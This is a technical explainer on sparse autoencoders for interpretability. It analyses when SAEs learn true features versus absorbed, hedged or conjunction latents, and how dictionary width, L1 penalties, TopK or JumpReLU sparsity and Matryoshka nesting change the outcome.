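| Latents | Needed | Child's, with parent's off | Parent's, with child's off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Nested parts | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Nested, after absorption | 0.29 | 20 | 5 |

Independent parts easily meet this condition. Nested parts fail it unless they point in exactly the same direction, because the child's latent is always off when the parent's is. Absorption replaces the parent and child latents with one for "parent without child" and one for "parent with child". These two never fire together, so each covers its full range while the other is off.

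For larger dictionaries, Dorrell shows that latents always pass if the others can still reach both extremes of their range when any one of them is off. Two features can therefore occur together most of the time and still pass, as long as some inputs contain one without the other. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on independent features, on features that were never both off, and on correlated features that sometimes occurred apart. The latents mixed the features meaningfully only where the condition predicted they would.

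The test's main weakness as a threshold is that it barely depends on the number of separating inputs. Because step 2 uses a maximum, a single input with the child on and the parent off can be enough to pass. The data with 5% of child-alone cases therefore pass, although the SAE trained on them with λ = 0.02 absorbed the parent completely. Dorrell's results for separate sources are cleanest when λ is close to zero, and he notes that a larger penalty mixes correlated sources slightly.

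Failing the condition rules a dictionary out, but meeting it doesn't show that the dictionary is the best one or even a local minimum. In the coloured-shape plane, when colour and shape are equally strong, the latents for separate colours and shapes meet the full condition for all four latents. Yet turning the cross they form by a small angle φ multiplies the L1 norm by cos φ, which lowers it. The condition doesn't detect this because it covers only changes proportional to φ, and the reduction here grows with φ².

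Dorrell tested about 14 million ordered pairs of latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations on text like its training data. For the same reason, an SAE that had absorbed every parent could also pass this test, so the result doesn't rule out absorption.

### The best dictionary for one nested pair

Dorrell's condition rules out separate latents for a nested pair but does not give the dictionary that would replace them. Levine's research agenda MAIS (Math for AI Safety) contains an answer for the smallest case, a population of only two features with one nested in the other. According to Plascencia, the optimal dictionary in this case has one latent on the parent and one on the normalised joint direction. The result assumes exact coding, meaning that each input gets its best activations without an encoder having to compute them.

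A short argument gives this optimum when parent and child always fire in the same proportion. Because decoder columns have length 1, the activations on any input must add up to at least the length of the reconstruction. The loss on an input $x$ therefore can't be lower than

$$\lambda\|x\|-\frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

and it reaches this value only if a single latent points exactly along $x$. The data contain just two directions, the parent and the joint direction, so two latents reach the lowest possible loss on every input. The argument doesn't require features at right angles or a minimum rate of co-occurrence. It works for any positive λ below twice the length of the shortest input.

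This result depends on the parent and child appearing in a fixed proportion. Suppose instead that both amplitudes vary independently between 1 and 2. The joint inputs spread over a range of directions, and if λ is close to zero, two latents must reconstruct all of them almost exactly. The best second latent then points along the input in which the child is twice as strong as the parent. This latent has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the child and 0.45 with the parent, so the child still falls short of the usual cutoffs for recovery.

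The wider the range of proportions, the closer this latent comes to the child. If the child can be arbitrarily strong compared with the parent, the best latents at a very small λ are the parts themselves, even though the child never fires alone. This fits the experiment with a varying parent, where the child's latent absorbed 0.78 of the parent instead of all of it. It also shows how nested features can fail Dorrell's test even when the optimum is very close to them, because the test detects that some absorption would lower the loss but doesn't measure how much absorption is optimal.

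Peng and colleagues' theorem about parent and child features requires the same kind of variation, along with a bound on the choice between children.

The two-feature optimum doesn't establish what larger dictionaries learn. Plascencia trained SAEs on 256 features with varying amounts of nesting, and none merged a pair in the way the theory describes. This raises the separate question of whether training reaches the optimum.

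### The thresholds side by side

Some of the available thresholds are shares of a feature's appearances, some are shares of all inputs, and others require only that a certain kind of input exist. *HiPACE* (2026) also uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent for a family such as "fruit" replaces the separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Its boundary for this outcome depends on the number of children $k$ in the family and on α, the size of what each child adds to the shared direction.

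| Setting | Threshold or tested rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two features that always fire together in fixed proportion | never apart | no reconstruction objective can separate them |
| Chanin and colleagues, four features, λ = 0.00003 | child alone in 75% of its appearances | perfect recovery |
| Same data with a nested child | child never alone | full absorption |
| Same features, imperfect nesting | child alone 5% of the time | partial absorption at λ = 0.005, full at λ = 0.02 |
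| Calculation for {1, 2} against {1, 1+2}, amplitudes of 1 | child alone in less than 2%, 11% or 27% of its appearances at λ = 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3 | full absorption has the lower loss |
| Till's example with three features and three latents, λ = 0.1 | joint event about 16 times as common as the rare feature | the conjunction displaces the rare feature |
| *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, calculation for an ideal plane | single-feature inputs above 59% (equal amplitudes) or 22% (independent amplitudes) | separate features have the lower loss |
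| Dorrell, one pair at right angles | each reaches at least its own average while the other is off; one input can be enough | the pair passes a necessary condition |
| Dorrell, features that each occur alone at least once, at right angles | the other features' average amplitudes, each divided by its amplitude when alone, sum to at most 1 | sufficient to pass the same condition |
| Dorrell, many equally common categories that exclude each other | no category present on about half of inputs | passes at any angles |
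| Peng and colleagues, fixed number of active features | any other given feature absent with probability of at least ρ > 0 | recovery of sufficiently common features, if amplitudes also vary |
| Plascencia on the MAIS result, two nested features | child never alone | the optimum has one latent on the parent and one on the joint direction |
| *HiPACE*, one parent latent against $k$ child latents | $\alpha^2k+\lambda\le\lambda k$ | the shared latent costs less |

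## How dictionary width changes the outcome

With $n$ colours and $m$ shapes, an SAE needs $n+m$ latents to represent the parts and $n\times m$ to represent the pairs. These numbers are equal only if $(n-1)(m-1)=1$, which means two colours and two shapes. The best-known experiment on combinations, in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, used this grid. The paper calls the case "really special" and predicts that SAEs will find the parts on larger grids, where each pair is much rarer than either of its parts.

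That expectation is right for an SAE with about as many latents as there are parts. A much wider SAE has enough latents to represent the pairs too, and a much narrower one can't represent all the parts.

### Larger grids

This example uses the grid of five colours and three shapes, with all eight features at right angles, amplitudes of 1, equally common objects and λ = 0.1. Eight part latents give a loss of 0.195 on every object. Eight pair latents match only eight of the fifteen objects, so the SAE has to approximate the other seven. For example, an SAE without a "red circle" latent could combine some "red triangle" with some "blue circle", but this would add some triangle and some blue that aren't in the input. Even with the best choice of eight pairs and the best activations for each input, the average loss is 0.49.

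| Grid | Parts (number of latents) | Same number of pairs | All pairs (number of latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.195 (4) | 0.139 | 0.139 (4) |
| 3 × 5 | 0.195 (8) | 0.49 | 0.139 (15) |
| 10 × 10 | 0.195 (20) | 0.71 | 0.139 (100) |

On the larger grids, latents for the parts give a much lower loss than the same number of latents for pairs. Once the dictionary has a latent for every pair, representing the pairs gives the lower loss again, even on the ten-by-ten grid, where each pair occurs on only 1% of inputs. The rarity of the pairs therefore matters only when there are too few latents to represent them all.

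At widths in between, an SAE can replace the parts one at a time. With ten latents on the three-by-five grid, it can replace "red" with "red circle", "red triangle" and "red square", which lowers the average loss from 0.195 to 0.184. Keeping all eight parts and adding two pairs lowers it only to 0.188. So "red" can disappear from the dictionary well before there is room for all fifteen pairs, much as more specific latents replace a latent for "the" in feature splitting.

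An ordinary encoder can compute these activations. A "red triangle" latent can add the strengths of red and triangle and subtract those of every other colour and shape. If an object's colour and shape are equally strong, the latent's activation is then zero for every object except a red triangle, whatever the overall strength.

### Several features active in each set

The grids above have one colour and one shape per input, but an example from an online discussion of SAEs has two sets of nine features, with an average of three active in each set. A dictionary of parts has 18 latents, six of which fire on a typical input. A dictionary of pairs has 81 latents, and 3 × 3 = 9 of them fire if each fires whenever both its parts are present. The dictionary of pairs is both larger and less sparse, so the researcher who gave the example expected a well-tuned SAE to learn the parts.

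When $j$ features are active in each of the two sets, $2j$ latents fire in a dictionary of parts and $j^2$ fire in a dictionary of pairs. Pairs are therefore sparser at $j=1$, the two are equally sparse at $j=2$, and parts are sparser for $j \geq 3$.

This argument is based on the number of latents, but the L1 penalty depends on the sum of their activations. With three features of amplitude 1 active in each set, the six part latents have an L1 norm of 6. Every part appears in three of the nine pair latents, so each pair latent needs to fire at only 0.47. Their L1 norm is 4.24, so the pairs still have a lower L1 penalty.

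Pair latents have another weakness, which is that each adds equal amounts of both its parts, so a dictionary of pairs always adds the same total from each set. If two features are active in the first set and four in the second, the pairs leave a squared error of at least 0.67, while the parts can reconstruct the input exactly. Such inputs would be common in the example, because three features are active in each set only on average. The prediction that the SAE learns the parts therefore seems right for a moderate penalty.

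### One latent for two features

Ideally, an SAE with fewer latents than features would learn some features, each in its own latent, and ignore the rest. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with one latent and two features. The features were orthogonal in a 50-dimensional space and had amplitudes of 1. Feature 1 fired on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 fired when feature 1 was active and when it was not.

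| Relation | Feature 2 when 1 is on | Feature 2 when 1 is off | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | feature 1 |
| Nested | 20% | never | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | a mixture at λ = 0.001, feature 1 at λ = 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

The team called the mixing hedging and blamed the reconstruction error for it. A short calculation supports them. Without a penalty, an SAE with one latent and a bias approximates the data by a line, and the line with the smallest squared error runs along the direction in which the data vary most. If the features fire with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and together with probability $p_{12}$, this line makes an angle θ with feature 1, where

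$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\,(p_{12}-p_1p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)-p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The formula applies when feature 1 varies more than feature 2, as it does in all four rows. The numerator is the covariance of the two features, which is zero for independent features, positive for the nested and positively correlated pairs, and negative for the last pair, so the formula gives the right sign in every row. For the nested pair, θ is about 14 degrees, so the latent contains a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. Chanin and colleagues measured a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

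In the independent run, the decoder bias pointed along feature 2 with a length of 0.2. That length equals the feature's average value, which is the best constant guess for a feature that no latent tracks. Testing only the latents would miss the bias's contribution.

A stronger penalty prevents hedging only in some cases. With positive correlation, a latent that includes some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In a nested pair, feature 2 never occurs alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire on any extra inputs. The team plotted the loss of a nested pair for every mixture of the two features, and raising λ from 0 to 0.1 left the minimum in the same place. A stronger penalty also doesn't help with negative correlation, since a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

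Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion from his conditions on optimal dictionaries. A dictionary can leave out a feature without mixing it into the other latents if, for each latent, the feature still varies widely on inputs where that latent is off. If "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is, a dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador" has to mix some of the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even when the two directions are at right angles. The condition becomes easier to meet as λ grows, which fits the positively correlated run.

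### Hedging at one width, absorption at the next

With two latents and λ = 0.001, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in both the positively and negatively correlated data. In the positively correlated data, feature 2 occurs alone in 60% of its appearances, so the recovery there agrees with the earlier experiments on how often parts must occur apart for an SAE to learn them individually.

An SAE with only one latent for a nested pair of features shows hedging, and adding a second latent replaces the hedging with absorption. Narrowing an SAE to get rid of absorption will therefore cause hedging instead. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder of the parent's latent in the same way, while absorption changes that latent's encoder but not its decoder.

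To look for hedging in SAEs for language models, the team added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder columns moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The movement was largest in SAEs with at most 4,096 latents. It shrank as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest SAE they tried on Gemma-2-2B.

### Five latents for twenty features

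Tied weights had prevented absorption in toy models with as many latents as features, but tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed similar problems. This led some of the researchers who had worked on absorption to test other widths. In their narrow runs, they trained an SAE with five latents on twenty mutually orthogonal features. From feature 0 to feature 19, the probability of a feature being active rose steadily to 0.3, while its amplitude fell from 20 to 1.

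Leaving out a feature raises the loss by the feature's probability times its squared amplitude. This product is highest for features 4 to 8, and when all twenty features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs recovered exactly these five. Having too few latents therefore doesn't by itself make an SAE learn combinations, at least when the features are uncorrelated.

The researchers then made feature 12 a parent of features 5 and 7, so that it fired whenever either of them did. The tied SAE had no latent left for feature 12, so it mixed some of that feature into the latents for 5 and 7. Each of these latents also included a small negative amount of the other's main feature. This probably corrects for inputs on which both latents fire, since together they would otherwise add too much of feature 12.

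The negative amounts also keep the two latents at right angles, so a penalty on similar decoder columns, such as the one Till proposed, would have no effect here.

The result was worse when the parent was feature 6, whose omission raises the loss most. The tied SAE assigned only two latents to mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7, and used the latent this freed for feature 3. The two mixed latents achieved most of the reconstruction that three separate ones would have, so combining features let the SAE represent an additional one. In Till's three-feature example, a combination instead replaces a rare feature.

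When the features were squeezed into 19 dimensions, which made them overlap slightly, the SAE again found features 3, 4 and 8 and mixed the other three.

The researchers also tried to prevent mixed latents by penalising latents for pointing towards inputs on which they fired weakly. They chose this penalty because a mixed latent fires strongly on its main feature and weakly when only the mixed-in parent is present. With feature 12 as the parent, the penalty restored all five features. With feature 6 as the parent, every latent matched a single feature, but none matched feature 6. They could not get the method to work well on a real language model.

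### More latents than features

The same researchers also gave an SAE more latents than it needed, with eight latents for four features. The features were independent and at right angles to each other, and each fired on 20% of inputs. Ideally, the SAE would learn the four features and leave the other four latents unused.

The untied SAE left only two latents unused. It learned a duplicate of one latent and a latent for the conjunction of features 0 and 1, though each of those features also had its own latent. When both features were present, only the conjunction latent fired. The two features occurred together on 4% of inputs, no more often than chance would predict. In the earlier four-feature experiment, an SAE with exactly four latents had recovered independent features perfectly, so spare width was enough to produce a conjunction without any correlation.

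The tied SAE learned the four features and left the other four latents unused, even when one feature was the parent of two others. Tied weights therefore help when an SAE has at least as many latents as features, but fail when it has fewer and the features are correlated. SAEs for language models probably meet both conditions for failure, which may explain why tying their weights did not solve the problem.

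### What unlimited width favours

The loss on an input is lowest when a single latent points exactly along it, as the calculation for nested pairs showed. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary can therefore have a latent for each input direction in the data.

Dorrell works out the case with a decoder bias. The directions become rays that start at the bias, and the narrowest dictionary with the lowest possible loss has one latent per ray. Inputs within λ/2 of the bias need no latent. When λ is very small, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs.

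The number of rays depends on the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in a plane, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. The colours and shapes with equal amplitudes also form a cross when stored in a plane, with one arm for each of the four colour-shape pairs, so extra width wouldn't change the best dictionary for them.

With independent amplitudes, nearly every input points in a different direction, so a wider dictionary can always reach a lower loss. Suppose two features at right angles are active on every input, with independent amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let λ be close to zero, so that reconstruction has to be almost exact. The best dictionary of two latents consists of the two features and gives an average L1 norm of 1. If the dictionary instead has 1,000 latents pointing in random directions in the same plane,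 they lie about a third of a degree apart on average, so nearly every input has a latent almost exactly along it. The average L1 norm is then about 0.77, the average length of an input. The random dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though it is untrained and contains no information about the features.

This works because a plane has only two dimensions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most inputs would be far from all 1,000 random latents. A commenter on *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* had described the same limit, in which an SAE gets perfect reconstruction and sparsity but throws away all the structure in the data. The commenter noted that reaching this limit would take exponentially many latents, and concluded that researchers don't fundamentally want reconstruction and sparsity, although optimizing for them gives reasonable results at practical widths.

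Till replied to the suggestion of a wider SAE by saying that it would learn more versions of the same pair. Those extra versions would be the first steps towards this limit.

### When one more latent lowers the loss

Dorrell also gives a test for whether an extra latent would help at a finite width. On each input, take the residual $e$, the part of the input that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose a new latent points along $e$ and fires on that input alone, with a small activation ε. The loss on the input changes by

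$$-2\varepsilon\|e\|+\varepsilon^2+\lambda\varepsilon$$

For small ε, this is negative if $\|e\|$ is greater than λ/2, so adding a latent lowers the loss if any input has a residual longer than that. If no input does, a dictionary that is already a local optimum has the lowest loss possible at any width.

Part latents fail this test as soon as two of them fire together. Each falls short of its target by λ/2. For features at right angles, the combined residual has length

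$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2}=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71\,\lambda$$

which is above the cutoff of 0.5λ. (Dorrell writes the penalty with a weight of 2λ, so in his notation the residual is √2λ and the cutoff is λ.) The residual points along the sum of the two features, so the latent that the test calls for is their conjunction. Once the dictionary contains it, the residual on inputs with both features at equal strength drops to λ/2, and they pass.

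If the dictionary has spare latents, using one for the conjunction lowers the loss however rarely the two features occur together. This also holds when the features aren't orthogonal. If their directions have cosine similarity $c$, the residual is $\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$ times the cutoff, and this factor is above 1 unless the directions coincide.

This is consistent with Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents, which independent parts pass easily, because that condition covers only latents already in use. The new test checks whether an unused latent should start firing. Four latents that each represent one of four independent features can therefore be stable in a dictionary of width four but improvable when a fifth latent is added, which matches what happened to the untied SAE with eight latents.

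Learning a conjunction can lower the average loss by very little. At λ = 0.1, it lowers the loss by 0.056 on each input where both features are active. If that happens on 4% of inputs, the average loss falls by 0.002, and if it happens on one input in 10,000, by less than 0.00001. The eight-latent SAE learned only one of the six possible pairs and left two latents unused, although by this calculation each unused latent could have lowered the loss. None of the SAEs that Plascencia trained merged a pair.

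Dorrell's test also assumes that a latent can fire on one input without firing on nearby inputs. Till's example showed that an ordinary encoder has trouble doing this when amplitudes vary.

According to *Hiding Data Helps* (2023), work on sparse coding had almost always assumed that the learned dictionary is the same size as the true one, so theories of recovery mostly don't cover wider dictionaries. A wider dictionary can contain the true one as a subset, which for an SAE would mean having a latent for every part as well as latents for combinations. But the three-by-five grid shows that adding latents for the parts may not lower the L1 objective once there is a latent for every pair.

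### Dictionaries nested inside one another

If narrow SAEs favour general features and wide ones favour specific combinations, one could train both at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first few latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full width. In their toy experiment, the loss is the sum over these groups:

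$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m}\Big(\|x-\hat x_m\|_2^2+\lambda\|f_{1:m}\|_1\Big)$$

Here $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $f_{1:m}$ contains their activations. This works against absorption because if the parent's latent stayed inactive on inputs containing both parent and child, the parent would be missing from the reconstruction in any group that includes the parent's latent but not the child's.

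One toy model has a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents absorbed the parent features into the latents for their children. A Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost perfectly, and its parent latents still fired when the child latents did.

The comparison may not be entirely even. The team adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's penalty during training to match the true average of 1.23 active features per input, and the training details list this adjustment only for that SAE. The same adjustment would not be possible for a language model, because nobody knows its true average.

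The smallest groups are also narrow SAEs, which hedge. Chanin and colleagues showed this with one parent and three children. The parent fired on 25% of inputs, and each child fired on 15% of those. Their SAE had four latents, and its only inner group was a single latent for the parent. They multiplied the loss of the inner group by a weight β:

| Weight on the inner group | Parent's latent |
|---|---|
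| β = 0 (an ordinary SAE) | encoder subtracts the children (absorption) |
| β = 0.25 | nearly perfect |
| inner latent trained only on its own loss | encoder adds the children (hedging) |

The two errors have opposite signs in the encoder, so the right weight makes them cancel. That weight depends on how often the children fire. When the team changed the children's rates to 2%, 20% and 50%, the best single weight was about 0.17, but the parent's latent still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged towards the most common one. The team started each run from the correct solution, so the experiment shows where the objective pulls an SAE, but not whether training from a random start would get there.

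Both toy data sets are trees, and neither includes a grid of colours and shapes. The losses for the three-by-five grid suggest that nesting would help there too, if the inner group had eight latents and the full SAE had fifteen. With both groups weighted equally and λ = 0.1, using the parts throughout would give a loss of 0.195 in each group, or 0.39 in total. Using the pairs would give at least 0.49 in the inner group and 0.139 in the full SAE, or about 0.63 in total. On the two-by-two grid, an inner group of four latents would not favour the parts in this way, because four latents are enough to represent all the pairs.

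## How the sparsity setting changes the outcome

Besides the width, an experimenter has to choose how sparse the SAE's activations should be. An L1 penalty sets this indirectly, by adding λ to the loss for each unit of activation, while TopK and its variants fix the number of active latents.

### One active latent or two

Suppose the input is a red triangle, with "red" and "triangle" at right angles and both amplitudes equal to 1. If only one latent can fire, a "red" latent misses the triangle feature and gives a squared error of 1, while a "red triangle" latent reconstructs the input exactly. If two latents can fire, separate "red" and "triangle" latents also reconstruct it exactly, so the combined latent no longer has an advantage.

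An L1 penalty has no such switching point. Lowering λ shrinks the conjunction's saving on this input but never reverses it.

The table shows the average squared error for the earlier comparison for two colours and two shapes, with a cap of one added. All four features are at right angles, there are four latents, and amplitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Amplitudes of colour and shape | Latents allowed | Parts | Pairs |
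|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Equal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Independent | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |

A cap of one favours the pairs here, but not on all data. If some inputs contain a single feature, the pairs have the lower error only if those inputs make up less than a third of the data (for independent amplitudes) or less than two thirds (for equal amplitudes).

BatchTopK, the batch version of TopK, allows an average number of active latents per input that isn't a whole number. In the data from Anders and colleagues where 75% of inputs contain a single feature, a dictionary of parts needs 1.25 latents per input on average, and a dictionary of pairs needs 2. Only the parts dictionary can reconstruct the data exactly when the average is set to 1.25. When it is set to 2, both can, so reconstruction no longer separates them.

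A third type, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold and applies a nearly constant penalty per active latent. In the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used for *Sparse but Wrong*, a latent with activation $a$ and a decoder column of length 1 adds a penalty of $\tanh(ca)$, which levels off near 1. With $c=4$, their setting for language models, separate latents for "red" and "triangle" at amplitude 1 add almost exactly 2 together, while a single "red triangle" latent adds 1. Merging them reduces the penalty by 1, compared with 0.59 under L1. Penalizing the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations thus gives the autoencoder a stronger incentive to learn this particular conjunction, unless the number is fixed in advance at the right value.

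### Below the true L0

*Sparse but Wrong* is the most detailed study of how many latents an SAE should activate per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the average number of features active on an input the true L0, and they trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0 set below, at and above that number.

Their smaller data set has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The pair then lowered L0 only to 1.8 for a second SAE and started training it from the correct solution, so that any change would have to come from the objective. The SAE moved away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each mixed in some of feature 0 but none of each other's features. When the pair made the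 correlations negative, the same four latents mixed in a negative amount of feature 0.

In terms of coloured shapes, the SAE learns a "triangle" latent with a little red in it, because triangles in the data are often red, rather than a strict conjunction such as "red triangle". The same hedging occurs in SAEs with too few latents. Here the dictionary has a latent for every feature, but the sparsity setting doesn't let the SAE use enough of them at once.

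A simplified case shows where the mixing comes from. Suppose the SAE can't spare a latent for feature 0. Let $q_1$ be the probability that feature 0 is active when feature $i$ is, and $q_0$ the probability when feature $i$ is not. With amplitudes of 1, the smallest squared error comes from a decoder bias that contains $q_0$ of feature 0 and a latent that points along

$$v_i+(q_1-q_0)\,v_0$$

If the features are independent, $q_1=q_0$ and the latent contains only feature $i$. Otherwise, the added amount of feature 0 has the same sign as the correlation, as in the experiment. If both features fire on 40% of inputs and $q_1$ is 0.6, the latent contains a third as much of feature 0 as of feature $i$, and the error from the missing feature falls from 0.24 to 0.21. At an L0 of 1.8, the SAE has to leave out a feature only occasionally, so the added amount should be smaller.

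### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

The larger data set has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with firing probabilities from 0.345 down to 0.05, random correlations between all the features, and a true L0 of 11. The SAEs have 50 latents.

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes correlated features, those for common features most of all |
| 11 | all 50 features exactly |
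| 18 | many correct latents, others that mix features |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true features and let it use only five latents per input on average. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance as the correct dictionary. According to the companion post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the latents had virtually no relation to the true features at an L0 of 1. One would expect this from the red triangle, since a single latent has to represent an input with about eleven features.

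The comparison slightly favors the trained SAE, because it has a decoder bias and the hand-built SAE with the correct dictionary does not. A bias can supply the average of whatever the SAE leaves out. By a rough estimate, the best bias would lower the hand-built SAE's error of 4.88 by about 0.6, so most of the gap would remain.

Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, assuming that a lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE. Below the true L0, a mixed dictionary would look better on such a plot than a perfect one.

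### Above the true L0

Setting L0 too high causes a different failure. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same problem, used 20 features with about five active at a time, where feature 0 made each of the others twice as likely to fire. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed feature 0 into all the other latents, and at 3 the mixing was stronger. At 6, some latents were slightly off, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but feature 0 was not systematically mixed into them. The post attributes this to the SAE having several ways to reconstruct the data perfectly, when nothing favours the right one. The same failure occurs on a small scale in the coloured shapes with 75% single features when an average of two latents are active.

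The two failures can offset each other. In the post, one SAE was trained on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one computed with the 4 strongest latents per input and the other with the 8 strongest. With equal weights, feature 0 got its own latent but still leaked into others. When the 8-latent error had 20 times as much weight as the 4-latent error, the SAE recovered all 20 features. This method doesn't require knowing the true L0 exactly, but it does require choosing one value below it, one above it, and a suitable weight.

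### Looking for the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a score that needs no list of true features. If every latent stands for one feature, most latents have nothing to do with a given input, and their decoder columns should be nearly at right angles to it. Mixed latents overlap with many more inputs. To compute the score for a batch of $b$ inputs:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from each input and take its dot product with every decoder column.
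2. Sort the results for the whole batch from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position $n\times b$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0.

A lower score suggests cleaner latents. Among SAEs trained on the 50-feature data with L0 values from 2 to 25, and five random starts for each value, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both $n=12$ and $n=18$. The average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns was also lowest at that L0.

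JumpReLU SAEs needed less searching. Over a wide range of penalty coefficients, their L0 settled near 11 on its own.

The order in which L0 values are tried matters, because training at a low L0 causes errors that persist after L0 is raised. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 was lowered gradually from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when it was raised from 2 to 11. An automatic procedure that adjusts L0 during training worked very well on the toy data but took a lot of tuning on language models. The companion post concludes that the only reliable method so far is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values.

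Researchers can use only the toy data to confirm that the score picks the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the score rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and the SAEs near that point did best at detecting known concepts with a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which the pair consider too low. But the score did not always rise again at high L0. On one layer of Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so a language model may have no single correct L0.

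The true L0 also depends on what one counts as a feature. For coloured shapes with equal amplitudes, it is 2 if the features are colours and shapes and 1 if they are colour-shape pairs, although the activations are the same either way. Setting L0 to 2 therefore assumes that the features are colours and shapes, which is what training the SAE was meant to reveal. The cosine-similarity score doesn't help to choose between the two in the plane that Anders and colleagues used, because the four part directions and the four pair directions have the same average similarity.

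### L1 and fixed-L0 training on the same data

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained both kinds of SAE on the same activations. These came from a small network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, representing 22 of the features well and dropping the other ten. The SAEs had 128 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if some decoder column had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

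| L1: average L0 | L1: share recovered | TopK: average L0 | TopK: share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 0.15 | 12.9 | 0.11 |
| 10.7 | 0.23 | 9.0 | 0.23 |
| 7.9 | 0.27 | 6.0 | 0.53 |
| 4.4 | 0.77 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so an input contained about 1.1 of the 22 features on average. Every setting in the table is above this true L0, and recovery improved as either method came closer to it. Reconstruction got worse as recovery improved, and the TopK SAE with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. The two methods did about equally well in the first two rows. TopK did clearly better in the last two, but its L0 was also lower there, which may explain part of the difference.

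The features in this test fire independently, so it provides little evidence about conjunctions, but it does confirm that an L1 penalty distorts activation strengths. When Bal kept each SAE's choice of active latents and refitted only their strengths, the L1 SAE's activations rose by 22.5%, while the TopK SAE's hardly changed.

Fixing the number of latents does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the simpler of two versions of the data. In the other version, where some features were more frequent than others, all four types found only the most frequent ones.

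The large benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso includes correlated and nested features. They automatically tuned L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to match the L0 of the other SAEs, at values from 15 to 45, where the true L0 was 34. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite their poor reconstruction, so changing the loss made more difference than choosing between a sparsity penalty and a limit on active latents. An SAE that picks its latents one at a time, each time fitting what the previous ones left over, had good reconstruction but poor latents. The true L0 isn't quite the right target here, because it counts features that had no latent in these SAEs, which had only a quarter as many latents as there were features.

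For nested features, an L0 close to the true one may not be enough to prevent absorption. The BatchTopK SAE in the absorption experiments had such an L0 and still absorbed the parent feature.

### Penalising similar decoder directions

Till doubted that any λ would give sparse latents without conjunctions, so he proposed adding another loss term equal to the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder columns. In his example, this sum is 0 for the dictionary {1, 2, 3} and 1.41 for {1, 2, 1+2}, because the conjunction has a similarity of 0.71 with each of its parts.

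Even a small weight on the new term can matter. At λ = 0.1, the conjunction lowers the loss by 0.056 on each input with both features. If the two features occur together on 4% of inputs, a weight of about 0.0016 on the new term cancels that reduction, even without counting the benefit of representing feature 3.

Till expected the penalty's weight to be hard to choose. If it is too high, the SAE may miss true features that point in similar directions, and if it is too low, overlapping combinations remain. He suggested a curve that penalizes close alignment heavily and slight alignment very little. A commenter objected that the encoder weights for "1 and not 2", "2 and not 1" and "both" are already mostly at right angles, so the penalty would have no effect. Till replied that he meant the decoder columns, which do overlap, and the commenter agreed.

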